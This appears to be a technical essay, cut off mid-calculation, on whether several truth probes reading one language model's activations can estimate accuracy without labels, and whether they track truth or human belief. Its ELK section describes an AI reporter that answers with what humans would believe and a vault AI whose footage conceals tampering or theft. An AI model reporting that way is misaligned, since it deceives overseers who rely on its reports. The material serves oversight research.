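# Dependence among truth probes that read one network's activations

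## Labels without an answer key, and probes as a source of them

A truth probe is a small classifier that labels a sentence true or false from the numbers a neural network computes while processing it. Researchers have fitted such probes to large language models (networks that learn to predict text) for several years, mostly using sentences whose truth they already knew. The case where nobody has the answers is harder and more useful. Statisticians faced this problem decades ago with human observers. If several doctors judge the same patients and make their mistakes independently, their pattern of agreement is enough to calculate how often each doctor is right, without knowing the true diagnoses.

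A researcher can fit as many probes as they like to one network, treat them as a panel of doctors, and run the same calculation. But all the probes read the same network, so their mistakes may have common causes. The network also learned from text that humans wrote, so it may represent what people believe as well as what is true. The question is whether the calculation can still work under these conditions, perhaps with help from statistical models for observers who are not independent.

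### From a sentence to a label

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how an embedding layer then turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), which a stack of further layers rewrites. Every token therefore has its own vector after each layer, and the network's activations are this vector at a stated layer and token. In the models that Bao and colleagues study, each token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's vector can depend on the whole sentence, and most truth probes read that vector.

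Take the sentence "The city of Bissau is in Congo", an example that Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad give in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2026). It is false, since Bissau is the capital of Guinea-Bissau. A researcher feeds it to Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, and copies out the activations at the last token after layer 12, where Bao and colleagues found true and false statements best separated. The result is a list of 4,096 numbers. A linear probe has one weight for each of them, plus an offset. It multiplies each number by its weight and adds everything up:

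$$g(h) = h \cdot \theta + \beta$$

Here $h$ is the activations, $\theta$ the weights and $\beta$ the offset, and the label is the sign of the total. In an example with three activations instead of 4,096, activations of (0.5, −1.2, 2.0), weights of (1.0, 0.5, −0.4) and an offset of 0.1 give 0.5 − 0.6 − 0.8 + 0.1 = −0.8. The total is negative, so the probe outputs −1, for false. Many probes also use a sigmoid function to convert the total to a number between 0 and 1, here 0.31. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad warn against treating this number as a probability, because a value near 0.5 may mean that the network has no settled answer, or only that the probe separates the two groups badly.

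The weight vector defines a direction in the space of possible activations, and the probe measures how far along that direction a sentence's activation lies. Researchers call this a "truth direction" when true sentences tend to lie further along it than false ones. The simplest way to find one is to average the activations of many true sentences and subtract the average for many false ones.

A direction found in this way might be an artefact of the fitting. To check, Bao and colleagues replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random ones and fitted four types of probe to sentences about animals, holding back 30% of the sentences for testing. They scored each probe by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen true sentence above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing scores 0.5. All four types scored between 0.50 and 0.58 on the random network and 1.0 on the trained one.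 The network had therefore learned the distinction between true and false in training, at least for simple sentences on one topic.

Probes fitted to one kind of sentence do not always work on others. The same researchers fitted probes to affirmative sentences and tested them on the negated versions, counting any AUROC above 0.5 as a pass. The probes failed on all six topics with Llama-2-7B and passed on all six only with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the most capable of the eight models. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, who worked with 16 models, were more pessimistic, finding that the common linear probes gave no reliable direction that transferred between datasets.

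A probe might pick up features other than truth. A feature is any property of the input that can be recovered from the activations, such as the topic or the language. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues, 2025) describes the two hypotheses behind most work of this sort. The linear representation hypothesis is that networks encode features as directions. The superposition hypothesis is that a network encodes more features than its activations have dimensions, so their directions have to overlap.

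A sparse autoencoder is meant to separate the overlapping directions. It is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary of many thousands. Each dictionary entry is a unit, also called a dictionary feature, and its weight is zero on most inputs. The autoencoder trains without labels, and a person later guesses what a unit responds to by looking at the inputs on which it is active. Applying a threshold to a unit's weight gives a +1 or −1 for every sentence, as a probe does. A label source is anything that gives each item a possibly wrong label, so the term covers probes, thresholded units and human annotators.

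### Accuracy from agreement alone

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, considered patient records in which many entries may be wrong and the patient's true response is unavailable. According to *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, a 1988 review of such methods by Walter and Irwig, their data included five anaesthetists' ratings of the same patients' fitness for surgery. The procedure starts with a guess at the true states, such as the majority opinion. It estimates each observer's error rates by comparing their judgements with the guess, uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the estimates converge. It assumes conditional independence, meaning that given an item's true label, one source's errors carry no information about another's.

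A simplified case shows why agreement is informative at all. Code true as +1 and false as −1, and write $Y$ for the correct label. Suppose that true and false items are equally common and that each source errs as often on the one as on the other. Source 1 gives the label $s_1$ and is right with probability $a_1$. The product $s_1Y$ is +1 when the source is right and −1 when it is wrong, so its mean is $a_1 - (1 - a_1) = 2a_1 - 1$. Nobody can observe this product, because nobody has $Y$. The product of two sources' labels, on the other hand, is there for anyone to see, and since $Y^2 = 1$ it equals $(s_1Y)(s_2Y)$. Under conditional independence the mean of that product is the product of the two means:

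$$\mathbb{E}[s_1 s_2] = (2a_1 - 1)(2a_2 - 1)$$

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Three-rious*, built a quick estimation method on this identity. Two sources give one equation in two unknowns, which is hopeless. Three sources give three equations in three unknowns. Writing $m_{12}$ for the mean product of sources 1 and 2, and so on,

$$(2a_1 - 1)^2 = \frac{m_{12}\, m_{13}}{m_{23}}$$

Suppose that three sources label 1,000 sentences. Sources 1 and 2 agree on 740 of them, 1 and 3 on 660, and 2 and 3 on 620. The mean product is the share of agreements minus the share of disagreements, so the three values are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Then $(2a_1 - 1)^2$ is 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, which makes $2a_1 - 1$ equal to 0.8 and $a_1$ equal to 0.9. Dividing 0.48 and 0.32 by 0.8 gives 0.6 and 0.4 for the other two sources, and hence accuracies of 0.8 and 0.7. (With 1,000 items, chance alone would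 move each mean by about 0.03, so real estimates are less tidy.)

The square root can also be −0.8, which gives accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Three sources that are mostly wrong in this way agree with one another exactly as often as three that are mostly right, so the agreement rates can't distinguish a set of accuracies from the set in which every accuracy *a* is replaced by 1 − *a*. Choosing between the two sets requires other information. Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, suggest assuming that most sources do better than chance. A few anchor labels, which are labels the researcher trusts, would also be enough.

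Parisi and colleagues handle unbalanced labels too. They measure a source by its balanced accuracy $\pi$, the average of its accuracies on true and false items, and write $b$ for the share of true items minus the share of false ones. The covariance of two sources (the mean product of their predictions after subtracting each source's average) is then $(2\pi_1 - 1)(2\pi_2 - 1)(1 - b^2)$. Since the last factor is the same for every pair, a researcher can rank the sources without knowing $b$. Finding the accuracies themselves requires $b$, and *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (2014) gives ways to estimate it from the same unlabelled predictions.

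Walter and Irwig applied the method to three experienced readers' examinations of chest X-rays from 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills. The readers were looking for thickening of the pleura, the lining of the lungs. All three found nothing in 1,513 men, all three found thickening in 34, and they disagreed on the remaining 145. From the counts alone, the method estimated that 5.4% of the men had thickening and that the readers missed 24%, 36% and 25% of real cases. The second reader may have been less accurate, but Walter and Irwig point out that he may have used different criteria, and that the figures are also consistent with correlated errors by readers 1 and 3. Data from three readers can't distinguish these explanations, because the model has seven unknowns (two error rates per reader, plus the prevalence) and only seven free counts, which leaves none to test its fit. A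 fourth reader would give fifteen free counts for nine unknowns, and the six extra counts would allow such a test.

The general result is a theorem of the mathematician Joseph Kruskal, which *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (Allman, Matias and Rhodes, 2009) extends to a wide family of models. For a hidden label with two values, three conditionally independent sources are enough to determine each source's error rates and the frequency of each label, up to a swap of the two label names, provided that none of the three is pure noise. Two sources are not enough, and the result also fails if the sources can depend on each other arbitrarily. For instance, the agreement counts would still be 740, 660 and 620 if the three sources tracked whether a sentence has an even number of letters, with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and each were right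 about truth half the time. Even a modest allowance for dependence can rule out a unique estimate. This happened when *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis* (Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe, 2021) added terms for dependence to the standard model of diagnostic tests, because the unknowns then outnumbered the data.

### Contrast-consistent search

The best-known attempt to find a truth probe without labels is contrast-consistent search, which Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. It uses the logic of negation within a single probe, whereas Dawid and Skene used agreement among several observers.

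For each yes-no question they wrote a contrast pair, the question followed by "Yes" and the same question followed by "No". One member of the pair is true and the other false. They ran both through the network and took the activations of each. Since the two texts also differ in the plain fact that one ends in "Yes", they subtracted from every "Yes" vector the average of all the "Yes" vectors, and likewise for "No", to remove that difference. A linear probe with a sigmoid then mapped each vector to a number between 0 and 1, $p^+$ for the "Yes" text and $p^-$ for the "No" text, and they adjusted its weights to make the sum of two loss terms as small as possible:

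$$\left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term enforces consistency by penalising pairs of numbers that don't add up to 1. Alone, it could be minimised by a useless probe that outputs 0.5 for everything. The second term penalises this probe because it is small only if one of the two numbers is near 0. A probe that outputs 0 for everything would minimise the second term, but the first term penalises it. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, compared with 0.25 for outputs of 0.5 and 0.5, and 1 for two zeros.

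Outputs of 0.1 and 0.9 also have a loss of 0.01, so the loss does not determine whether a high output means "true" or "false", and the global flip is possible again. Burns and colleagues reported whichever of the two readings was more accurate on the test questions, which requires knowing the answers. They sketched a way to choose without labels, using the logic of "and", but did not rely on it in their results.

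Averaged over ten datasets and five models, the probes were right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time after a correction for bias towards one option, and a probe that Burns and colleagues fitted with the true labels reached 83.7%. They also tested the effect of putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. Most of the models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of the probe on its activations went from 82.1% to 83.8%. Burns and colleagues took this as evidence that activations can hold an answer that the output lacks. A footnote in their paper weakens the point a little, since a prefix of correct answers had a similar effect on the model, so the drop may only have been a reaction to an unusual prompt.

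The models in that study are far weaker than those of 2026, and later researchers found that features other than truth can satisfy the same two loss terms. The study's aim has lasted, and so has its observation that logic and agreement can replace part of an answer key.

### Truth, the network's belief and human belief

A probe that meets such conditions has found a label that behaves consistently, and that label could be at least three things. Truth, $Y$, is the correct label of an item. The network's belief, $M$, is the label that the network treats as correct, where "belief" doesn't imply that the network has a mind. Human belief, $H$, is the label that the relevant humans would give. A network may well represent $H$, since knowing what people think helps to predict what they write.

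Suppose that the relevant humans think, as many people do, that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Suppose also that a network learned largely from newspapers of the 1910s, when the Australian parliament sat in Melbourne, and treats Melbourne as the capital, while a smaller amount of recent text has given it a record of the popular mistake. The three labels then come apart:

| Statement | Truth ($Y$) | Network's belief ($M$) | Human belief ($H$) |
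|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of Australia is Canberra. | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| The capital of Australia is Sydney. | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| The capital of Australia is Melbourne. | −1 | +1 | −1 |

Because there are only two labels, at least two of the three columns must match on any single statement. The difference appears across a set of statements, and here each pair of columns agrees on just one row.

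Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad raise this objection to most work on truth probes, in which researchers fit probes to labels that follow human knowledge and then describe the result as what the network knows. In the Bissau example, a person can check a map and label the statement false, but the network may never have seen the name during training, in which case $M$ has no value. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad therefore fit probes with three outputs (true, false and neither), and report that networks encode a third signal distinct from the other two. The algebra of agreement in its simplest form has no third value, and a probe with two outputs has to label every unfamiliar statement true or false.

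### Why anyone would want a panel of probes

Human labels are least reliable on the questions where they are most needed. Burns and colleagues argue that a network trained to imitate human text may reproduce human errors, and that one trained on human ratings may produce errors the raters cannot detect. Finding out what such a network has learned about questions its evaluators cannot check is known as the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. A probe fitted to human labels does not obviously solve this problem, since the labels may contain the same errors. Agreement among sources can be used without labels, except for any needed to settle the flip.

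Probes are also easy to produce in large numbers. Once a network has processed a set of sentences, fitting one more probe takes almost no extra compute, and a researcher can vary the layer, the token, the sentences used for fitting, the type of classifier or the random starting point. Burns and colleagues started each search ten times and kept the probe with the lowest loss. A sparse autoencoder adds thousands of units to choose from. Walter and Irwig thought three to five observers a reasonable compromise, partly because the computation grew quickly with their number. With many sources, the accuracy of each can be estimated from many different triplets, and Fu and colleagues take the mean or median of these estimates. The estimated accuracies then serve as weights in a vote. On simulated and real data, the weighted vote that Parisi and colleagues propose was typically more accurate than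 most of the sources in it.

Parisi and colleagues also suggest that advisers who have not communicated, or algorithms that differ in design or draw on independent sources of information, might come close to conditional independence. Probes on one network can differ in design, but they all draw on the same computation. A similar problem arises in medical testing. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, a 2024 simulation study, lists the use of several tests that measure the same biomarker as a typical cause of failure of the assumption, and notes that ignoring the resulting dependence can bias estimates of the tests' accuracy.

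## What independence requires of probes that share activations

Whether probes make their mistakes independently depends on what one holds fixed. One argument against panels of probes is that any fault in the shared activations reaches every probe, so their mistakes can't be independent and the algebra of agreement fails. The argument leaves open what is held fixed, so it doesn't show that the mistakes must be dependent, though probes on one network may well share most of their mistakes in practice.

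If the activations are fixed, the probes are trivially independent, because a fitted probe has no randomness of its own and its output on a given vector is a constant. If nothing is fixed, any two probes that beat chance are dependent, because both tend to output +1 for true sentences. The estimation method relies on this dependence, but it also requires the probes to be independent with $Y$ fixed, that is, among the true sentences alone and among the false ones alone. True sentences differ in topic, length and wording, and their activations differ accordingly. Two probes err together when they respond to these differences in similar ways, but probes that read the same vector can respond differently.

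Human annotators can share a source of error too. The three readers in Walter and Irwig's study looked at the same films, so a blurred film could mislead all of them. But two radiologists have learned from at least partly different cases, and each forms their own impression of the film, whereas two probes depend on the same training text and the same internal processing of each sentence. If the text repeated a falsehood often enough, the network's belief $M$ may be false, and every probe that reads $M$ will then be wrong about the same sentence. A hundred accurate readers of $M$, fitted to the network that learned from newspapers of the 1910s, would all label "The capital of Australia is Melbourne" true. Their errors might be independent given $M$, but they would be strongly dependent given $Y$. Radiologists who learned from one textbook have the same problem to a lesser degree.

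### The covariance condition

For linear probes, the condition for independence is a short formula. Write a sentence's activations as $h = \mu_Y + \varepsilon$, where $\mu_Y$ is the average for sentences with label $Y$ and $\varepsilon$ is whatever is particular to this sentence. Let $S$ be the covariance matrix of $\varepsilon$, the within-class covariance, and suppose that it is the same for true and false sentences. Once $Y$ is fixed, a probe with weights $w_1$ varies only through $w_1^\top\varepsilon$, so for two probes

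$$\mathrm{Cov}(g_1, g_2 \mid Y) = \mathbb{E}\left[(w_1^\top \varepsilon)(\varepsilon^\top w_2)\right] = w_1^\top S\, w_2$$

The two outputs can be independent given $Y$ only if this number is zero. If $\varepsilon$ is normally distributed, zero is also sufficient. The +1 and −1 labels are then independent given $Y$ too, because each is obtained by thresholding one of the outputs.

The formula contains $S$, so the angle between the two weight vectors does not settle the matter. Take activations with only two numbers, where true sentences average one unit more than false ones on both, and where

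$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

One probe reads the first number, with weights (1, 0), and the other reads the second, with weights (0, 1). Their directions are perpendicular, but within a class their outputs have covariance $w_1^\top S\, w_2 = 0.8$ and variance 1 each, so the probes' errors correlate at 0.8.

With normal noise and a threshold halfway between the class averages, each probe is right 69% of the time. Two independent probes of that accuracy would agree on 57% of sentences, but these two agree on 82%. If a third activation and a third probe follow the same pattern, every pair agrees on 82% of sentences, so every mean product is 0.64. The formula for three sources then gives $2a - 1 = 0.8$, an accuracy of 90% instead of the true 69%. With only three sources, no counts are left over to detect the error.

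Two probes can give nearly the same outputs even when the plain cosine between their weight vectors is low. Researchers often use this cosine to judge how different two probes are. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) compares five probe directions for each of several behaviours, such as deception, and describes cosines well below 1 as a sign of "genuinely different directions". This is correct as a statement about geometry, but it doesn't show that the probes' outputs differ. Suppose three activations vary independently, with variances of 100, 0.01 and 0.01, and two probes have weights (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3). The weight vectors are almost perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.1, but the probes' outputs correlate at 0.999 because the activations hardly vary in the dimensions where the weights differ.

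Real activations resemble this example more than one might expect. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found that the activations in their data, vectors of 8,192 numbers from Llama-3.3-70B, had fewer than 100 effective dimensions. They also fitted a probe to all their kinds of truth and deception at once, removed its direction from the activations, fitted another, and so on until they had five mutually perpendicular directions. All five separated true from false well in every domain, and the accuracy of the first ranged from 0.85 to 1.00. Perpendicularity gives no reason to count them as five independent sources of evidence, so how much such probes duplicate one another has to be measured.

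A better comparison weights the cosine by the covariance of the activations, which turns it into the correlation between the two probes' outputs. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, fitted probes to 24 datasets and tested how well each ranked the items of the others. Within each group of datasets and each model, a straight line through the weighted cosine accounted for at least 93% of the variation in the AUROC. For the plain cosine the figure ranged from 72% down to 6%. Their weighted cosine does not measure conditional dependence, however, because they use the covariance over all sentences, true and false together. When the two classes are equally common, that total covariance is

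$$\Sigma = S + \tfrac{1}{4}\,\delta\delta^\top$$

where $\delta$ is the difference between the class averages. The covariance that anyone can observe between two probes is therefore $w_1^\top S\, w_2 + \tfrac14 (w_1^\top\delta)(w_2^\top\delta)$, shared error plus shared success.

In the two-number example the observed covariance is 1.05, of which 0.8 is shared error and 0.25 comes from truth. Without labels, the total covariance doesn't determine this split. The same $\Sigma$ would arise if the class averages were two units apart and $S$ had 0.25 on its diagonal and 0.05 elsewhere, but each probe would then be right 98% of the time instead of 69%. The distribution in the second case would have two visible humps, but these would show only that some two-valued property divides the sentences, which need not be truth.

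### Probes built to be independent

We can also use the covariance condition to construct independent probes. In the two-number example, probes with weights (2, −1) and (−1, 2) satisfy $w_1^\top S\, w_2 = 0$, so with normal noise they are exactly independent given $Y$, although the ordinary cosine between their weight vectors is −0.8. Each is right about 65% of the time, slightly less often than each probe in the perpendicular pair.

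The general method uses whitening, a change of coordinates after which every activation has variance 1 within a class and no two activations covary. In whitened coordinates, perpendicular directions give independent probes if the noise is normal. Let $d = \sqrt{\delta^\top S^{-1}\delta}$ be the distance between the class averages in these coordinates, which is the largest gap, in standard deviations, that any linear probe can achieve between true and false sentences. If we rotate $k$ perpendicular axes until each makes the same angle with the line joining the two averages, each axis gives a probe with a gap of $d/\sqrt{k}$, and the $k$ probes are independent given $Y$. Here $d$ is 1.05, so two probes each have a gap of 0.75.

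The recipe works whenever $k$ is no larger than the number of activations, so reading the same vector can't by itself make probes dependent. But the panel's outputs together contain no more information than the best single probe's output, because summing them increases the gap relative to the noise by a factor of $\sqrt{k}$, back to the best single probe's $d$.

In practice, whitening requires $S$, and estimating $S$ requires labels. Even with labels, the estimate is delicate. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte report values of $d$ that average 285 over the truth datasets at one layer of Llama-3.3-70B, which, if taken literally, would allow thousands of independent, nearly perfect probes. But they computed $d$ on the same half of the data that they used for fitting, at most about 2,000 examples in 8,192 dimensions. With more dimensions than examples, some direction will perfectly separate almost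 any labelling of the training items. Their argument about transfer needs only a large $d$, but building independent probes would require reliable estimates of both $d$ and $S$. The estimate of $S$ must be especially reliable in the dimensions where activations hardly vary, because whitening magnifies those.

### What the data-processing inequality adds

The data-processing inequality gives a more careful version of the opening argument. This theorem of information theory covers any chain in which $Y$ influences the activations and the probes see $Y$ only through the activations. In such a chain,

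$$I(Y;\, g_1, \ldots, g_k) \le I(Y;\, h)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. However many probes a researcher fits, the panel as a whole can't reveal more about truth than the activations do. The same ceiling applies to doctors who see only one film.

With normal noise, the squared gaps of conditionally independent linear probes add up to at most $d^2$. This limit rules out having many independent probes that are all good, but it does not prove dependence, since the rotated probes satisfy it and are independent. Suppose the best linear probe on some network is right 95% of the time, so that $d$ is 3.29 and $d^2$ is 10.8. A probe that is right 70% of the time has a gap of 1.05, whose square is 1.1. At most nine probes of that quality can be independent given $Y$, so fifty such probes on this network cannot all be independent given $Y$,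 whatever their angles.

Probes must become dependent sooner when each is nearly as good as the best one. In whitened coordinates, the angle between the best direction and a probe with a gap of $c \cdot d$ has cosine $c$. Two probes with $c = 0.9$ each lie 26 degrees from the best direction and therefore at most 52 degrees from each other, so their errors have a correlation of at least 0.62. The perpendicular pair in the two-number example has $c = 0.95$, and its correlation of 0.8 is the lowest possible for probes that good. The usual practice of building a panel from the best probe for each layer or dataset favours probes that tend to make the same mistakes because of this geometry.

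### The symmetry between truth and human belief

A researcher might hope to reverse the reasoning: if several probes pass every test of conditional independence, then the label that makes them independent must be truth. The following derivation, which is new and not taken from the literature, shows why this fails. It assumes that activations are a sum of three parts,

$$h = aY + bH + \varepsilon$$

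where $H$ is human belief, $a$ and $b$ are fixed vectors that are not multiples of each other, and $\varepsilon$ is normal noise with covariance $S$, unrelated to $Y$ and $H$. Truth and human belief may be correlated with each other to any degree short of being identical. A probe with weights $w$ and offset $\beta$ then outputs

$$g = (w^\top a)\,Y + (w^\top b)\,H + w^\top\varepsilon + \beta$$

If the probes' weights all satisfy $w^\top b = 0$, their outputs contain only truth, $Y$, plus noise, with no contribution from $H$. Whitening and rotation then produce a set of probes that are independent given $Y$. If the weights instead satisfy $w^\top a = 0$, the outputs contain $H$ plus noise, and the same steps produce a set of probes that are independent given $H$. The two proofs are identical except that $a$ is exchanged with $b$ and $Y$ with $H$.

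Suppose that a network has six activations, that the first three are $Y$ plus independent noise of variance 1, and that the last three are $H$ plus the same kind of noise. The signs of the first three form a panel of probes that are independent given truth, and the signs of the last three form a panel of probes that are independent given human belief. Each probe matches its own target 84% of the time, and the agreement formula gives 84% for both panels, but for the second panel this is its accuracy about human belief, not truth. Adding more probes from either family wouldn't reveal the difference, because they would fit the model of conditional independence equally well. Any other two-valued property could take the place of $H$, such as whether the number of letters is even, as in the earlier example.

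Fitting probably usually produces probes that respond to both variables, with $w^\top a$ and $w^\top b$ both nonzero. Given $Y$, human belief is then a shared error that adds $(w_1^\top b)(w_2^\top b)\,\mathrm{Var}(H \mid Y)$ to the covariance of two probes. Someone who knew the true labels could choose weights so that the noise covariance cancels this term. The outputs would then be uncorrelated given $Y$ but still not independent, because $H$ takes two values and is not normal.

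A check for normality would probably not catch this. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte found that their probes' outputs were mostly close to normal within each class, with 79% of kurtosis values (a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are) within ±1. If $H$ split a class evenly and accounted for half of the variance within the class, this would lower the kurtosis by only 0.5.

### Whether one network offers separate views

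In *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, Blum and Mitchell (1998) divided the description of a web page into two views, the words on the page and the words in links that point to it. They assumed that each view would suffice to classify the page, and that the two were independent given the class. They proved that, under these assumptions, a weak predictor can improve to any desired accuracy from unlabelled pages alone, provided that the class is learnable from noisy labels. They first thought the independence somewhat plausible, because different people write the page and the links, but the strength of the theorem made them reconsider, and they remark that the assumption is "not really so plausible after all". Independence is still more plausible for their two views than for probes, since a single network produces all the activations that the probes read.

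Steinhardt and Liang (2016), in *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*, showed how to estimate a classifier's error without labels if its input splits into three views that are independent given the label. They note that the views themselves may be dependent as long as the classifier's scores on them are not, and the covariance condition requires the same of probes. To test the method, they had to create the independence by building each image from three different images of the same digit, taking every third pixel from each. They list as an open question what happens when views are only partly independent.

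The views can be dependent if the label has subtypes, such as different ways of writing a 4. They then need only be independent given the subtype, but each view must provide enough scores to tell the subtypes apart. The pair ($Y$, $H$) is such a subtype, since it has four values and each determines $Y$. But the method recovers the four groups without identifying which is which. The groups can be paired by truth, by human belief, or by whether the two agree, and the data do not determine which pairing is right.

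In *Co-Training and Expansion*, Balcan, Blum and Yang replaced independence with a weaker property. In one of their examples, the second view is a copy of the first with a single coordinate redrawn at random, and their version of co-training still succeeds. However, their proof requires learners that are never wrong when confident, and it concerns training a good classifier, not estimating a given classifier's accuracy. Such heavily overlapping views remain a problem for estimating accuracy.

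Layers are the most obvious candidates for views inside a network. Each layer takes the previous layer's output as its input, so later layers inherit much of the noise in earlier ones. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, fitted a probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For simple facts, probes from late layers pointed in similar directions, while those from early layers differed. Probes fitted to sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" at layers 4 to 10 separated true from false almost perfectly, but on negated sentences their AUROC was close to 0, meaning they almost always ranked false sentences above true ones. The network had not yet disentangled truth from negation at those layers. An early and a late probe can therefore make different errors, but only because the early probe reads something other than truth.

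Varying the wording of the input might be an easier way to get views. Poulis and colleagues compared probes on bare sentences with probes on the same sentences after the question "Is the following correct?". For simple facts the two directions were almost perpendicular, but the directions for differently worded questions were closely aligned. These are plain cosines, so they don't measure how much the probes' errors overlap. Burns and colleagues used nine wordings per dataset on average, and their probes' accuracy had a standard deviation of 3.2 percentage points across wordings. This doesn't measure the overlap either, because two probes that are both right 70% of the time may fail on the same sentences or on different ones.

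EleutherAI used paraphrases in a method for finding truth directions with few or no labels. They scored each statement by averaging over its paraphrases and subtracting the score of its negation, and they report that this pooling had a large effect on performance. Some of the noise in a probe's output may therefore come from wording, although the reported effect combines paraphrases and negations. Adding a term that favoured directions giving all paraphrases the same score helped slightly at best. Averaging over paraphrases can remove only errors that vary with wording. If the network treats Melbourne as the capital of Australia, it presumably does so in every paraphrase, and the error would remain after averaging.

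Probes can also be trained on different sentences. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, probes trained on definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction or ethics each worked well on the other four. Probes trained on sycophantic lies, in which the network changes its answer to match what the user believes, did not transfer to those five. Transfer between two sets of sentences shows that both probes pick up a property the sets share, but all the probes still read the same vector when they label a new sentence. The errors of two probes overlap to the extent that $w_1^\top S\, w_2$ differs from zero, and changing the training sentences changes only the weights, not $S$.

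## Human belief as a rival explanation of agreement among probes

If every probe in a panel responded to the number of letters in a sentence, researchers would soon notice, because the probes would do no better than chance on sentences whose truth was already known. Probes that read human belief are harder to detect, since people are usually right. On sentences that researchers can label with confidence, human belief $H$ and truth $Y$ mostly coincide, so probes that read either one give mostly the same outputs. The outputs differ where people are mistaken, but the researchers' labels are likely to be wrong there too.

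### Two reporters that fit the same labels

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses an imaginary vault to explain the problem. An AI system operates the vault's defences to keep a diamond safe. It contains a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The system considers many sequences and carries out one whose predicted footage looks good to people. The footage may look good because the diamond stays where it is, or because someone swaps it for a convincing fake or tampers with the camera. The predictor can get the footage right after a swap or tampering only if its internal computation takes account of what happened, so it holds information that the footage lacks.

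To extract that information, Christiano and colleagues considered training a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People would label only scenarios simple enough for them to understand fully, in the hope that the reporter would also answer correctly in the others. Two very different reporters would fit these labels perfectly. A *direct translator* finds the part of the computation that represents the diamond and puts it into words. A *human simulator* answers with what a person watching the predicted footage would conclude. After a swap that no viewer could detect, the translator answers no and the simulator answers yes, but the training data contain no such cases. If the labelers make mistakes, the simulator fits the labels better than the translator because it reproduces those mistakes.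 The translator outputs $M$ and the simulator outputs $H$.

Christiano and colleagues then looked for training data that would favour the translator. A person could operate the vault, invent a trick that would fool other people, and label the outcome using their knowledge of the trick. A reporter that simulated an ordinary viewer would get such cases wrong. But a reporter that simulated a viewer who checks for every trick a human might invent would fit all the labels and still miss a theft that relied on physics no human knows. AI assistants could teach the operator more physics, but Christiano and colleagues saw no guarantee that this would keep up with what the predictor learns in training.

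Training may not avoid the simulator, even though the simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason and the translator only has to find a few concepts. The model of human reasoning has a fixed size, while the size of the translator depends on how far the predictor's concepts are from human ones. If the predictor represents the vault as atoms or fields, a rule that converts these into the number of people in the room could be longer than the model of human reasoning. Christiano and colleagues thought a penalty on computing time was more promising, since the translator can reuse work that the predictor has already done, but they could not show that it would always favour the translator. They were looking for any plausible case in which a method fails, so their argument shows that the simulator can be simpler, not that it usually will be.

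In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for solutions to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) and received 197 proposals. *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample to each main family of proposals. Several entrants suggested rewarding a reporter whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes but the footage does not. A reporter that simulates a human viewer could earn this reward by using the internal state as a random number to choose among the situations the viewer would consider possible. This counterexample, like several others, assumes that simulating a person is much simpler and faster than translating the predictor's internal state.

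A linear probe is too small to simulate a person. It has one weight per activation, so it can output $H$ only if the network has already computed $H$ and stored it where a weighted sum can recover it. This makes the problem narrower than in the vault example, but a penalty on complexity can no longer be expected to help. If the activations contain both a direction for $M$ and a direction for $H$, the probe needs exactly one weight vector to read either. Which one the fitting finds depends on the labels, if there are any, and on which feature is more prominent in the activations.

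Human labels can favour $H$ here too. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, note that some features would match truth almost perfectly on the usual test sentences, such as whether a sentence is true and commonly believed, or whether a particular person believes it. If some labels are wrong, a probe for common belief may fit them better than a probe for truth. For example, if $H$ matches $Y$ on 80% of sentences and people supply the labels, a probe that reads truth perfectly scores 80% against those labels, while one that reads human belief perfectly scores 100%. Levinstein and Herrmann took their probes' failure on negated sentences as a sign of such substitutes. Bao and colleagues, whose probes handled negation in more capable networks, attribute that failure to the network rather than the probes.

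### What agreement measures when every probe reads human belief

Agreement among probes needs no labels, so it avoids the errors in them, but it does not avoid $H$. Suppose that true and false sentences are equally common, and that $H$ matches $Y$ on 80% of each. Every probe in the panel outputs $H$, except that it slips on a random 10% of sentences, independently of the other probes. A probe is right about truth when people are right and it doesn't slip, or when people are wrong and it does:

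$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$$

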